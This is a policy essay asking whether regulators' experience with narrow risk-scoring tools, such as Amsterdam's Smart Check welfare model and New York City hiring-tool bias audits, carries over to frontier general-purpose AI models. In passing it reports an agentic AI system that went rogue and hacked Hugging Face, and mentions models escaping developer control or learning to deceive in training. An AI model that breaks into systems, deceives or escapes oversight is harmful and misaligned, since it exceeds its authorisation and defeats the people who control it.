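# Does Experience Regulating Narrow Predictive Tools Carry Over to Frontier General-Purpose AI Models?

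## Risk scores, general-purpose models and what transfer would mean

From the mid-2010s, governments regulating artificial intelligence focused mostly on narrow predictive tools. These tools do one job and produce a score, a class or a recommendation, such as the chance that a defendant will offend again, a ranking of job applicants, or a flag on a benefit claim that might be fraudulent. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, attention shifted towards general-purpose models. Developers train these models on broad data without one task in mind, and people then put them to many uses by writing instructions for them ("prompting") or by training them further. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

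Some governments now oversee both risk scores and general-purpose models, and the European Union does so under a single statute, the AI Act of 2024. If a decade of work on risk scores helps with frontier models, a legislature can rely on the offices and methods it already has. Otherwise, it has to build new ones while the technology keeps changing.

### From old case files to a decision about a person

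Smart Check, a welfare fraud tool that the city of Amsterdam developed and then abandoned, shows how a narrow tool works from end to end. It is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated such algorithms in five European countries. The city also ran the newsroom's tests on data that privacy law kept it from sharing.

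In Amsterdam, a staff member screens welfare applications and passes the doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city wanted a model to do the screening. It hoped for fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

The city first labeled each previously investigated case as worth investigating or not. It then used a learning algorithm to find how 15 facts about an applicant ("features") related to those labels. The features drew on records of housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None stated gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that a seemingly neutral feature can stand in for either. The model calculated a score for each new application, and any application scoring above 0.56 was sent for closer review.

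According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether each flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third, in another department, made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications the model had not flagged. A score therefore did not reject anyone by itself, but a high score could lead to a home visit.

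The old case files were unreliable training data. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", while the city's staff flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries in their ordinary work. The city also admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. A model trained on such files reproduces earlier caseworkers' suspicions, including their prejudices.

Before it let the model touch real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. With the true answers in hand, the city could compare groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

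| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

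Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the flag rate, the false positive share and the false positive rate, while Dutch applicants fare worse on the false discovery rate. Better engineering would not remove this conflict. If p is the share of a group that is worth investigating, FDR is the false discovery rate and TPR is the share of cases worth investigating that the tool catches, then the false positive rate equals p/(1−p) × FDR/(1−FDR) × TPR. The table implies a p of about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch ones. When p differs between groups, a tool that makes mistakes cannot give both the same FDR, TPR and false positive rate, so somebody has to choose which of these to equalise.

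Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished. But when the city tried the model on live applications in mid-2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, and they found problem cases at about the same rate as before. The city shelved the project that November.

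Rotterdam gained very different experience to pass on in the same decade. Lighthouse Reports found that from 2017 until mid-2021 Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a model that used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city told the newsroom that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

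### The regulator's usual work

Amsterdam did on its own most of what an outside regulator would ask for. The work usually has five parts, all present in the Smart Check case. The first is defining the decision, here whether to investigate an application. The second is checking accuracy against known outcomes, which the re-investigations supplied. The third is comparing groups, which regulators call a bias audit when they require it as a formal test. The fourth is documenting the tool, often with an impact assessment, a written review of whom a system affects and how its operator will limit harm. Amsterdam carried out several, including ones on data protection and human rights. The fifth is naming a person to answer for the result.

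Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this routine is feasible because the tool has a single fixed task, which settles in advance what a right answer is. The routine still has weaknesses. The test on old applications did not predict the pilot's results. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use but still includes the city's claim that it judges applications better than staff do. The routine did catch a bad tool before the city adopted it permanently, but only because the city tested it on live cases and was willing to stop.

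### How general-purpose models differ

Narrow tools and language models differ first in how they are trained. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a narrow tool learns from examples labeled with the right answer, as Amsterdam's case files were. The developer of a language model instead uses "self-supervision", hiding words in a very large body of text and having the model fill them in, so that the text itself supplies the answers. Through this training the model forms an internal representation of language, which it then uses for tasks nobody trained it to do.

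The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the later stages of development. The first large training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers, and combines it with other software, such as content filters, web access and a chat window, to make a system. ChatGPT is a system, and the models inside it can also be used in other companies' products. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

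The second large difference is the range of uses. Wang and colleagues list hiring, lending, children's stories, legal drafting and computer code, each of which raises its own legal worries, from discrimination to breaches of client confidentiality. The Pulitzer Center reported that fraud investigators and data scientists in Amsterdam spent years on one use. Relins and Birks observe that a new use of a general-purpose model takes about as much work as writing a prompt. A regulator who wants to begin by defining the decision therefore has no finite list to work from.

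Responsibility for a general-purpose model is also spread across more organisations. Amsterdam both built and used Smart Check, so one body knew the data, the purpose and the people affected. A general-purpose model may pass from its developer to a company that adapts it, then to one that builds an application on it, then to a deployer, which uses it on people or tasks. The developer may never learn of that use, and the deployer usually cannot inspect the training data.

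The two categories can overlap. A welfare office could prompt a general-purpose model to produce a fraud score, and the applicant would face the same home visit as if a narrow tool had produced it. Wang and colleagues still count such a model as general-purpose even after further training for that one prediction, because the training does not change how the model originated.

### What "frontier" adds

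Several lawmakers have used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply, to identify the most capable models. California's 2025 act on frontier developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The act also requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition every year, starting by January 2027, which suggests that the legislature expected it to become outdated.

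The threshold reflects a concern that a frontier model may be dangerous because of what it can do for whoever holds it, whereas Amsterdam's tool could do harm only through the decisions it informed. The California act covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

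Such harm can occur before a model is released. A fraud score does no harm while it sits on a developer's computer, but frontier developers use their new models internally, often before anyone outside knows about them. California therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, quarterly by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Commission's AI Act help desk tells companies to notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

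Frontier models also increasingly work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that an agentic OpenAI system went rogue in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, days before the EU's enforcement powers over frontier models began. Supervising welfare scores does not prepare an official for a tool that breaks into another company's computers.

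### Four parts of capacity, four possible answers

Institutional capacity consists of the concepts, staff, tools and legal powers a public body can draw on when it regulates. The false positive share is a concept that let Amsterdam state whom its mistakes would burden. The city's team of fraud investigators and data scientists is an example of staff capacity, as is the EU's unit for evaluating frontier models, which had 36 people when its powers began. An impact assessment is a tool. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the legal powers the European Commission gained over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026: it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

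These parts do not move at the same speed. A legislature can extend a power to a new technology with one clause, but it cannot give an official the skill to use that power the same way. Nor is a borrowed phrase in a new statute enough to count as transfer, which requires that the older capacity lead to better results than starting afresh. Four answers are possible:

- Full transfer: an office applies what it learned on risk scores to general-purpose models, with minor changes, and regulates them about as well.
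- Partial transfer: some capacity carries over and some does not. Skill in demanding and reading a company's documents might survive the move, for instance, while accuracy checks against known outcomes fail.
- No transfer: the experienced office does no better than a new one would.
- Harmful transfer: the experienced office does worse, because old habits mislead its staff. An inspector used to risk scores might take good results on a fixed test as proof that a model is safe in every use, or trust a human reviewer to catch errors in fluent prose as readily as in a number.

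Whether regulatory experience carries over may well depend on the use. An employer who prompts a general-purpose model to rank applicants is making a familiar kind of decision, and hiring discrimination law still applies. Whether the same model could run a cyberattack is a question that does not arise with the risk scores used in welfare offices. One could consistently argue that the experience transfers fully to the ranking but not at all to the cyberattack.

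### The evidence and its common weakness

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Theoretical arguments address which assumptions the older rules depend on, and researchers have tried the older tests on language models. Governments, including California's, have published inventories of their own systems, and auditors have checked some of them. Successive laws from the same legislature show what lawmakers kept and dropped. Bank and health regulators have had to decide whether their existing rules reach general-purpose models. The staffing of the new frontier offices and the record of enforcement are also evidence.

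Only a handful of governments have regulated both technologies, which limits all of this evidence. Nobody can observe how California would have handled frontier models without its earlier work on automated decisions. Places that regulated risk scores early may also have more money, more technical staff or more AI companies, and any of these could explain later success in regulating frontier models.

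The frontier laws are also very new. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on these models, made its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As late as mid-October, Euronews ran the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). New York's law on frontier models takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

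The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services from August 2026 to December 2027. The AI Office is therefore enforcing rules on general-purpose models well over a year before the act's main duties for tools like Smart Check apply, the reverse of the expected order. Any experience with narrow tools that Europe brings to frontier models has to come from older law and from projects such as Amsterdam's.

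The results of frontier regulation will be hard to interpret even once they exist. A welfare score produces thousands of decisions, and an auditor can count the wrong ones. Catastrophes of the size the California act addresses are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the regulator did its job. Much of the relevant documentation also won't be public. AGORA's text of the act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning in 2027.

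## The theoretical case: what rules for predictive tools take for granted

Frontier regulators have produced few results, so much of the argument about transfer rests on theory. The usual method is to work out what the older rules assume about the technology and then ask whether a general-purpose model meets those assumptions. Wang and colleagues did this for AI law in general in March 2026, and Relins and Birks did it for policing that July. Both papers conclude that much of the older approach to regulation depends on a tool having one fixed job. Wang and colleagues recommend that lawmakers regulate uses, while Relins and Birks recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose models in operations until somebody can show how the models behave in that setting.

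### One definition for two technologies

Wang and colleagues begin with bills that treat predictive and generative AI as a single technology. New York's Assembly Bill A6453-B, a version of the state's RAISE Act on frontier models, defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which describes a risk score well enough. But its provisions against the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are clearly meant for large generative models. New Mexico's House Bill 60 has the opposite problem. Its definition covers systems that generate content, but its disclosure requirements suit predictive tools. They cover who owns or supplied the datasets and the "factors in the data" behind an output.

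Amsterdam could have met the New Mexico requirement by handing over its list of 15 features. A developer whose model learned from billions of documents has no such list for a paragraph of text. The New Mexico fault is probably more serious than the New York one, because the rule would require developers to supply something they cannot, while a loose definition does little damage if the duties apply only to the right companies.

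### Four differences

Hiring tools, credit scores and tenant screening all help somebody make a decision about a person. Wang and colleagues argue that this shared function brings shared risks, so lawmakers could write general rules on notice, explanation and discrimination that apply in any field. The uses of a general-purpose model have no shared function. Writing a bedtime story raises different concerns from deciding on a loan, so a rule on the model itself can address only what is common to every use, which in practice means technical quantities such as size and training compute. These are easy to measure but reveal little about harm in any one use. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

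Evaluation also depends on the tool having a fixed job. The evaluator of a narrow tool sets aside some labeled cases, runs the tool on them and counts the errors. The target is clear, the inputs are limited, and a second evaluator with the same data gets the same answer. Evaluators of general-purpose models mostly use benchmarks, sets of questions, often multiple-choice, meant to measure an ability such as reasoning. Benchmark scores are a weak guide to performance in a real job, and each deployer's prompts and further training change the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues call it a "framing trap" to judge a model apart from the people and institutions around it. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm.

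That criticism is stronger for some harms than for others. No developer can find out in advance whether a model's advice will mislead a loan officer, because that depends on the bank. A developer can, however, test before release whether a model can write a working cyberattack, since that depends much less on who is using it.

The third difference is that generative models raise new legal concerns. Narrow tools raised few copyright questions beyond whether a developer could train on protected works, while a generative model can also reproduce them. It can produce libelous falsehoods or clone a voice for a fraudulent phone call, and it may help somebody trying to build a biological weapon. Each of these problems falls under a body of law with its own experts and practices. Courts in copyright cases weigh originality and fair use, while officials who guard against biological and nuclear weapons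 rely on precaution, control of materials and international agreements. An office whose experience is in hiring discrimination has neither skill, but other departments of the same government may well have both. This difference therefore weakens the case for transfer within one office more than the case for transfer across a whole government.

The fourth difference is the long chain of companies between a model's developer and the person it affects. Liability usually stops at harms a company could foresee, which is why people don't sue telephone makers over crimes planned by phone. Under American product liability law, a supplier of parts is liable if the part was defective, if putting it into the larger product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in that work. This rule assumes that the part is still recognisable afterwards. Fine-tuning alters the model itself, so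 a court would have to reconstruct who changed what, at great expense.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should still be held responsible when the chain is long, because they are few, they keep control of the core system, and the rest of the industry depends on them. They also point out that legislators can handle long chains. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider. So a long chain makes the old approach to responsibility slower and more expensive, but not unworkable.

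### Regulating uses, with an exception for catastrophe

Their first recommendation is that lawmakers regulate what AI systems do and the results, rather than the technique behind them. They draw this lesson from European law on genetically modified crops, which singled out one method, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got commercially useful crops that may be just as risky or more so.

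They would allow rules based on technical properties, such as a compute threshold, only as a last resort. They would require that regulating uses be impractical for the risk in question, that the harm be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and that the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. Their model case is nuclear safety, where it would be unacceptable to wait for a meltdown and then apply liability law. They accept that catastrophic misuse of general-purpose models, such as engineering a pandemic, could justify such rules.

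California's act on frontier developers deals almost entirely with that kind of harm. The criticism of model-level rules therefore applies mainly to attempts to govern ordinary uses through the model, and largely does not apply to the frontier statutes, as long as legislators keep the thresholds up to date.

The third recommendation is to examine the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps between an intention and a harm. For a biological weapon, it runs from a malicious aim to an idea, then to a pathogen's genome as data, a live organism, and finally growing, testing and releasing it. A regulator lists the barriers at each step, identifies which existing laws rely on them, and asks whether AI lowers them. A model might shorten the reading and experimental design, or suggest uncontrolled ingredients. Wang and colleagues think weapon makers will probably still need materials and a laboratory,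 so screening orders for dangerous biological materials and licensing the researchers who work with them would still do some good. Biosecurity officials have the relevant experience here, and they may never have worked with predictive risk scores.

### What building a narrow tool forced police forces to find out

Police forces were early users of risk scores and facial recognition, and Relins and Birks trace much of today's public-sector guidance on AI to disputes over those tools. Official guidance repeatedly covers accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. Relins and Birks' central claim is that these concerns were manageable for narrow tools because building one required developers to do much of the work of addressing them.

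The builders of a model that predicts reoffending had to define reoffending, gather labeled cases, and train the model to reduce a measure of its errors, so the tool came with an error rate. They could then compare errors by ethnicity or age and adjust the training data where the errors differed. They could also vary one input at a time to see which ones changed the score, or choose a simpler model that a person could read. Because the output was a single score, a police force could state what the tool had contributed and which officer was responsible for acting on it. Findings from one force also helped others that used a tool for the same task. Such tools were expensive to build, so there were few enough for auditors to keep track of.

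Relins and Birks claim that this made it possible to find the faults in narrow tools, not that it made the tools safe. They cite several that were unsafe.

General-purpose models break the link because a police force can have a working tool without defining anything. A summary of a witness statement can mislead by what it leaves out even if every sentence is true, and there is no agreed standard for a good summary from which to calculate an error rate. Even where success can be checked automatically, the check may not be enough. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, who found that code that passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use.

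When a language model writes police reports, bias appears in the wording rather than in error rates. The model may describe one ethnic group as "aggressive" and another, behaving in the same way, as "distressed". Someone has to read the reports closely to notice, and a police force may produce thousands of them. Passing a standard bias benchmark is also limited reassurance, because Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that language models which passed direct tests for bias still associated race with criminality and weapons when tested indirectly.

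A language model will readily give a fluent reason for any answer, but Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such reasons frequently leave out what drove the answer. Accountability then suffers too, because an officer who would check a score may read a well-written report as if a colleague had sent it. In experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

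Relins and Birks are especially critical of human review, the safeguard that police guidance recommends most often. They argue that someone reviewing a risk score adds knowledge the tool lacks, but someone reviewing a summary has to know what the full file contains, and once they have read it, the summary has saved them no time. This seems right for omissions, but it is overstated as a general rule, since checking work often takes less time than doing it and a supervisor can check a random sample.

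They also doubt that officials can sort uses into high and low stakes, as many older frameworks require. For example, a supervisor might rely on an incident summary, which seems like routine paperwork, to decide whether a child needs protection.

### A pause, and what would end it

Relins and Birks make four recommendations. Guidance should state which of its provisions apply to narrow tools and which to general-purpose models. Police forces should prefer a narrow tool wherever the data and skills to build one exist. They should pause operational use of general-purpose models until evaluation methods and findings exist for particular police tasks. An independent national body should produce that evidence, decide when it is good enough, publish its reasoning, and have the power to suspend a system. The body would need to test again when a model changes, because a judgment on one version does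 not cover the next. Relins and Birks want the pause now because staff habits and money already spent make it hard to withdraw a system later.

Their rule is that a system's category follows "the model, not the wrapper". If a language model does any step in a process, even pulling a few fields out of free text, the whole system counts as general-purpose. This seems too broad, because some uses of language models are fairly well defined. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024), Relins, Birks and Lloyd had themselves studied one such use, spotting signs of vulnerability in police incident narratives, and *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) took up the same task with UK police logs. People can label the same narratives and compare their labels with the model's, so accuracy can again be measured, even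 if the people sometimes disagree.

Such a tool's explanations are still unreliable, and it may still change when its developer updates the model. But the argument about accuracy applies to open-ended output, and the wrapper rule extends it to systems that output one of a few categories. Research on single tasks is, however, also the sort of evidence that would end the pause Relins and Birks propose.

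### The case for old experience

An official who has spent ten years on discrimination in hiring could accept nearly all of this and still expect to be useful, since the same law applies whichever kind of tool ranked the applicants. Wang and colleagues themselves list hiring, lending and housing among the uses of general-purpose models that raise the old concerns again. Their main recommendation, to regulate uses, would bring those uses to the regulators who already handle them.

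The long chain of companies even helps this side of the argument. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a developer's documentation under the EU's AI Act is generic, and that the developer probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank using its model in Frankfurt and one in London. The bank is much better placed to find out, and it already has a supervisor. In 2026, bank regulators issued guidance that addresses how far their existing approach extends. A supervisor can also require the deployer to name a use and test the model for it, which restores much of the routine that Amsterdam followed.

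The more general argument is that organisations learn new things faster when they already know related ones. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) coined that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They started from psychology. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already have, so students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier. In one experiment, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than those learning it as their first programming language.

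Members of an organisation also learn who knows what, inside and outside it. Cohen and Levinthal also describe a "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice the signs that it should return, and returning costs more the longer it waits.

This is a serious argument that regulators' experience carries over. An office that has spent years regulating risk scores knows what a decent validation report contains, which questions vendors avoid, and whom to ask for advice. A new office has to learn all of this while the models change. Governments that ignored risk scores might also be slower to see why frontier models matter.

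But the same article contains most of the counterarguments. Learning is harder in unfamiliar fields, and expertise changes only in small steps, so the benefit of past experience depends on how closely the two subjects are related, which is the point in dispute. A team that shares one specialised language communicates well internally but can stop learning from outsiders. Cohen and Levinthal also borrow Levitt and March's idea of a "competency trap", in which an organisation that does well with an inferior method keeps practising it and never gets good at the better one. When electronics replaced electromechanical parts in calculators, a number of established makers left the business. A regulator that is good at bias audits could similarly keep ordering them from frontier developers because its staff know how to read them.

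Hiring technical staff does not easily solve this problem. Cohen and Levinthal report that new hires take considerable time to become effective, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. They also stress the intensity of practice. In experiments, learners who stopped practising one kind of problem before they had reliably mastered it got little help from that practice with the next kind. If regulators learn the same way, an agency that barely enforced a law on hiring tools has gained very little to carry over.

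All of this concerns firms, and the article's statistical test uses their research spending, an indirect sign of how much they value learning. A regulator may misjudge a technology for years without the financial losses that would alert a firm to its mistake.

### A parallel from drug regulation

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask a similar question about drug regulation. Several people had proposed that the United States license frontier models much as its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Companies must test their medicines, and the FDA uses the results to decide whether they may sell them. Carpenter and Ezell write that this is possible because the product is identifiable, the firms are known, the likely side effects have measurable probabilities, and the regulator can see that testing and development are going on.

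Frontier AI fits most of these assumptions badly. Regulators have decades of statistics on liver damage from drugs, but no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability. Downstream companies can alter a model after approval, and it's unclear when the altered version is a new product. Testers can also miss risks they have not imagined, as when financial stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

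Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless say they have not shown that approval is impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and clinical trials improved. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn about definitions, testing and oversight from lighter AI rules in the same way. But they worry that the worst harms may arrive before regulators have learned enough, and the drug precedent offers little reassurance because that process took more than half a century.

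### Uses, models or developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a third target, the large companies that develop frontier models. They think rules on models become outdated too quickly. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by using more computation while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Counting training compute also raises questions, such as whether to include the computation that generated artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and restarted. A rule that applied once a model showed dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them.

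Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to rules on uses bears directly on the case for relying on experience with older tools. Some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would take shape in training, and the people using the model could neither detect nor fix them. A regulator who oversees only the model's use would therefore step in too late. Rules on uses can also apply very broadly. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs or services, and required risk plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

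Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead let a characteristic of the company, such as its yearly spending, decide whom the rules cover. Their illustrative wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or measure. The duties could be light, such as regularly disclosing new capabilities and the tests that found them. They could also include a written plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent safety auditors. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not commit to a particular set of duties, but they want the rules to cover matters that no rule aimed at models would touch, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or screens its staff for saboteurs.

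Their precedent is financial regulation, where products change fast and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. They concede that rules for the biggest spenders will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models from smaller companies.

This proposal would use familiar regulatory skills. Scholars call the approach management-based regulation, which *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes as requiring firms to evaluate the risks their business creates and to plan how to manage them. An inspector reads the plan, checks whether the company followed it, questions the person responsible, and traces an incident back to a decision. Officials who have reviewed impact assessments of hiring or welfare tools have done some of this, and bank examiners have done far more. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of bank examiners in the United States at over 60,000 in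 2022, and these examiners work with hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. Banking regulators' tests for deciding when several companies are really one would also help against a developer that split its research budget among subsidiaries.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a better case for borrowing from financial supervision than from the auditing of risk scores, which they do not discuss. But even a bank examiner, who can confirm that a developer ran the evaluation it promised, would need new technical knowledge to judge whether that evaluation could have found a dangerous ability.

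Lawmakers can combine targets. California's 2025 act places duties on companies but uses a compute threshold for models to determine which companies they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible halfway step. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favors matching the threshold to its purpose, using capability tests where the concern is misuse and the number of commercial users where the concern is dependence on one model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, likewise recommends frontier rules that complement rules on uses. Much of the disagreement over targets goes away once each side specifies the risk it has in mind.

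### What a defined use restores

Some of the critics' arguments show that an older practice cannot be made to work for general-purpose models. Others show only that the practice needs a defined use, which a regulator can demand. The table sorts the practices by which kind of argument applies to them.

| Older practice | What it takes for granted | General-purpose model, no fixed use | The same model held to one use |
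|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy check | A known right answer | Nothing to check against | Works for a score or category, poorly for free text |
| Comparison of groups | Countable errors | Bias may sit in the wording | Works for decisions, can miss wording |
| Explanation | A few known inputs that a tester can vary | Fluent but unreliable reasons | Tester can vary inputs; the model's own reasons stay unreliable |
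| Human review | A reviewer who knows something the tool does not | Reviewer must redo the work | Works for a flag, poorly for a long summary |
| Impact assessment | A known purpose and known people affected | No finite list of either | Works until the model, prompt or purpose changes |

Accuracy checks and group comparisons become usable again in many cases when the deployer fixes the use, provided that the output is also bounded. They can be applied when an employer has a language model sort applicants into "interview" and "reject", but not when an officer asks for a summary of a case. How well they work in the first kind of case has to be measured. The argument about explanations is stronger, because even when the deployer fixes the use completely, the model can still give a plausible reason that has little to do with the result.

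Defining a model's intended use does not prevent catastrophic misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore the purpose the deployer specified, and someone who steals the model's weights can run it without a deployer. The older approach of regulating by intended use therefore doesn't address these dangers, and the useful experience comes from fields such as biosecurity and financial supervision.

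It may also be hard in practice to hold a model to one use, because users can give it a new task by writing a new prompt. A police force that has approved a model for sorting incident reports may find its officers using it to draft witness summaries the following week. Whether deployers can prevent that, and whether regulators would notice, depends more on logs, contracts and inspections than on the theory.

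We also can't tell from theory how much an experienced office gains. Cohen and Levinthal give reasons to expect both faster learning and a competency trap, but no way to predict which effect will be stronger in a given agency. Finding out would require comparing what experienced and new offices asked frontier developers for, and which problems each caught that the other missed.

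## Tests and measurements: applying bias audits and accuracy checks to language models

In theory, a regulator can again compare results across groups once a deployer limits a general-purpose model to one use and has it output a decision or a score. Hiring is a good place to check this because New York City already requires bias audits of hiring tools and employers have begun to use language models to read applications. Since 2024, several research teams have audited language models acting as recruiters, some with tens of thousands of invented applicants. Another team has tried to measure bias in AI agents that make everyday choices rather than select people.

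### How to calculate an impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the law bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and information about the audit is public. The auditor must report several figures, including the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group.

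Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent. Men are the most-selected group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Auditors usually compare the ratio with 0.8, a benchmark from the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that deals with job discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that benchmark, and ten more interviews for women would have raised it to exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 imposes no legal duty when the ratio is low, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

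Chance can account for part of such a gap. If the applicants are a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the women's ratio runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.89. An auditor can be fairly sure that the tool selects women less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied and the tool had selected 20 of the men and 15 of the women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval would run from about 0.44 to 1.29, and the tool might favor women. The city's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave key elements of that requirement unclear.

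The rules also require auditors to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real decisions, unless there are too few records, in which case they may use test data, such as invented applicants. Auditors may not infer an applicant's race or sex from other details. An employer that never asked its applicants for this information could therefore have thousands of decisions on file but too few that an auditor may use.

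The calculation needs a defined decision, a pool of applicants, a selection from that pool, and a group label for each applicant. The auditor doesn't need to know how the tool works, so the method is a natural candidate for transfer. But only some uses of a general-purpose model supply what it needs:

| What the audit needs | Language model set up to screen résumés | General chat assistant | Dangerous capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack |
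|---|---|---|---|
| A defined decision | Interview or reject | None, since users ask for anything | None |
| A pool of applicants | Everyone who applied | Users, who are not applying for anything | None |
| A selection | Those who get an interview | Nothing to count | Nothing to count, and no rate of past outcomes |
| Group labels | Available if applicants gave them | Mostly unknown | Not relevant |

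### Weaknesses that come with the ratio

Some problems with the impact ratio are as old as the measure and apply equally to narrow tools. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), members of a company that sells such audits, recognize that the city chose the ratio because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. For the same reason, equal ratios don't show that the tool judges applicants accurately. An employer who picked interviewees by lottery would have ratios close to 1 for every group, given enough applicants.

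A low ratio is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the tool is biased or that the women who applied had less relevant experience than the men.

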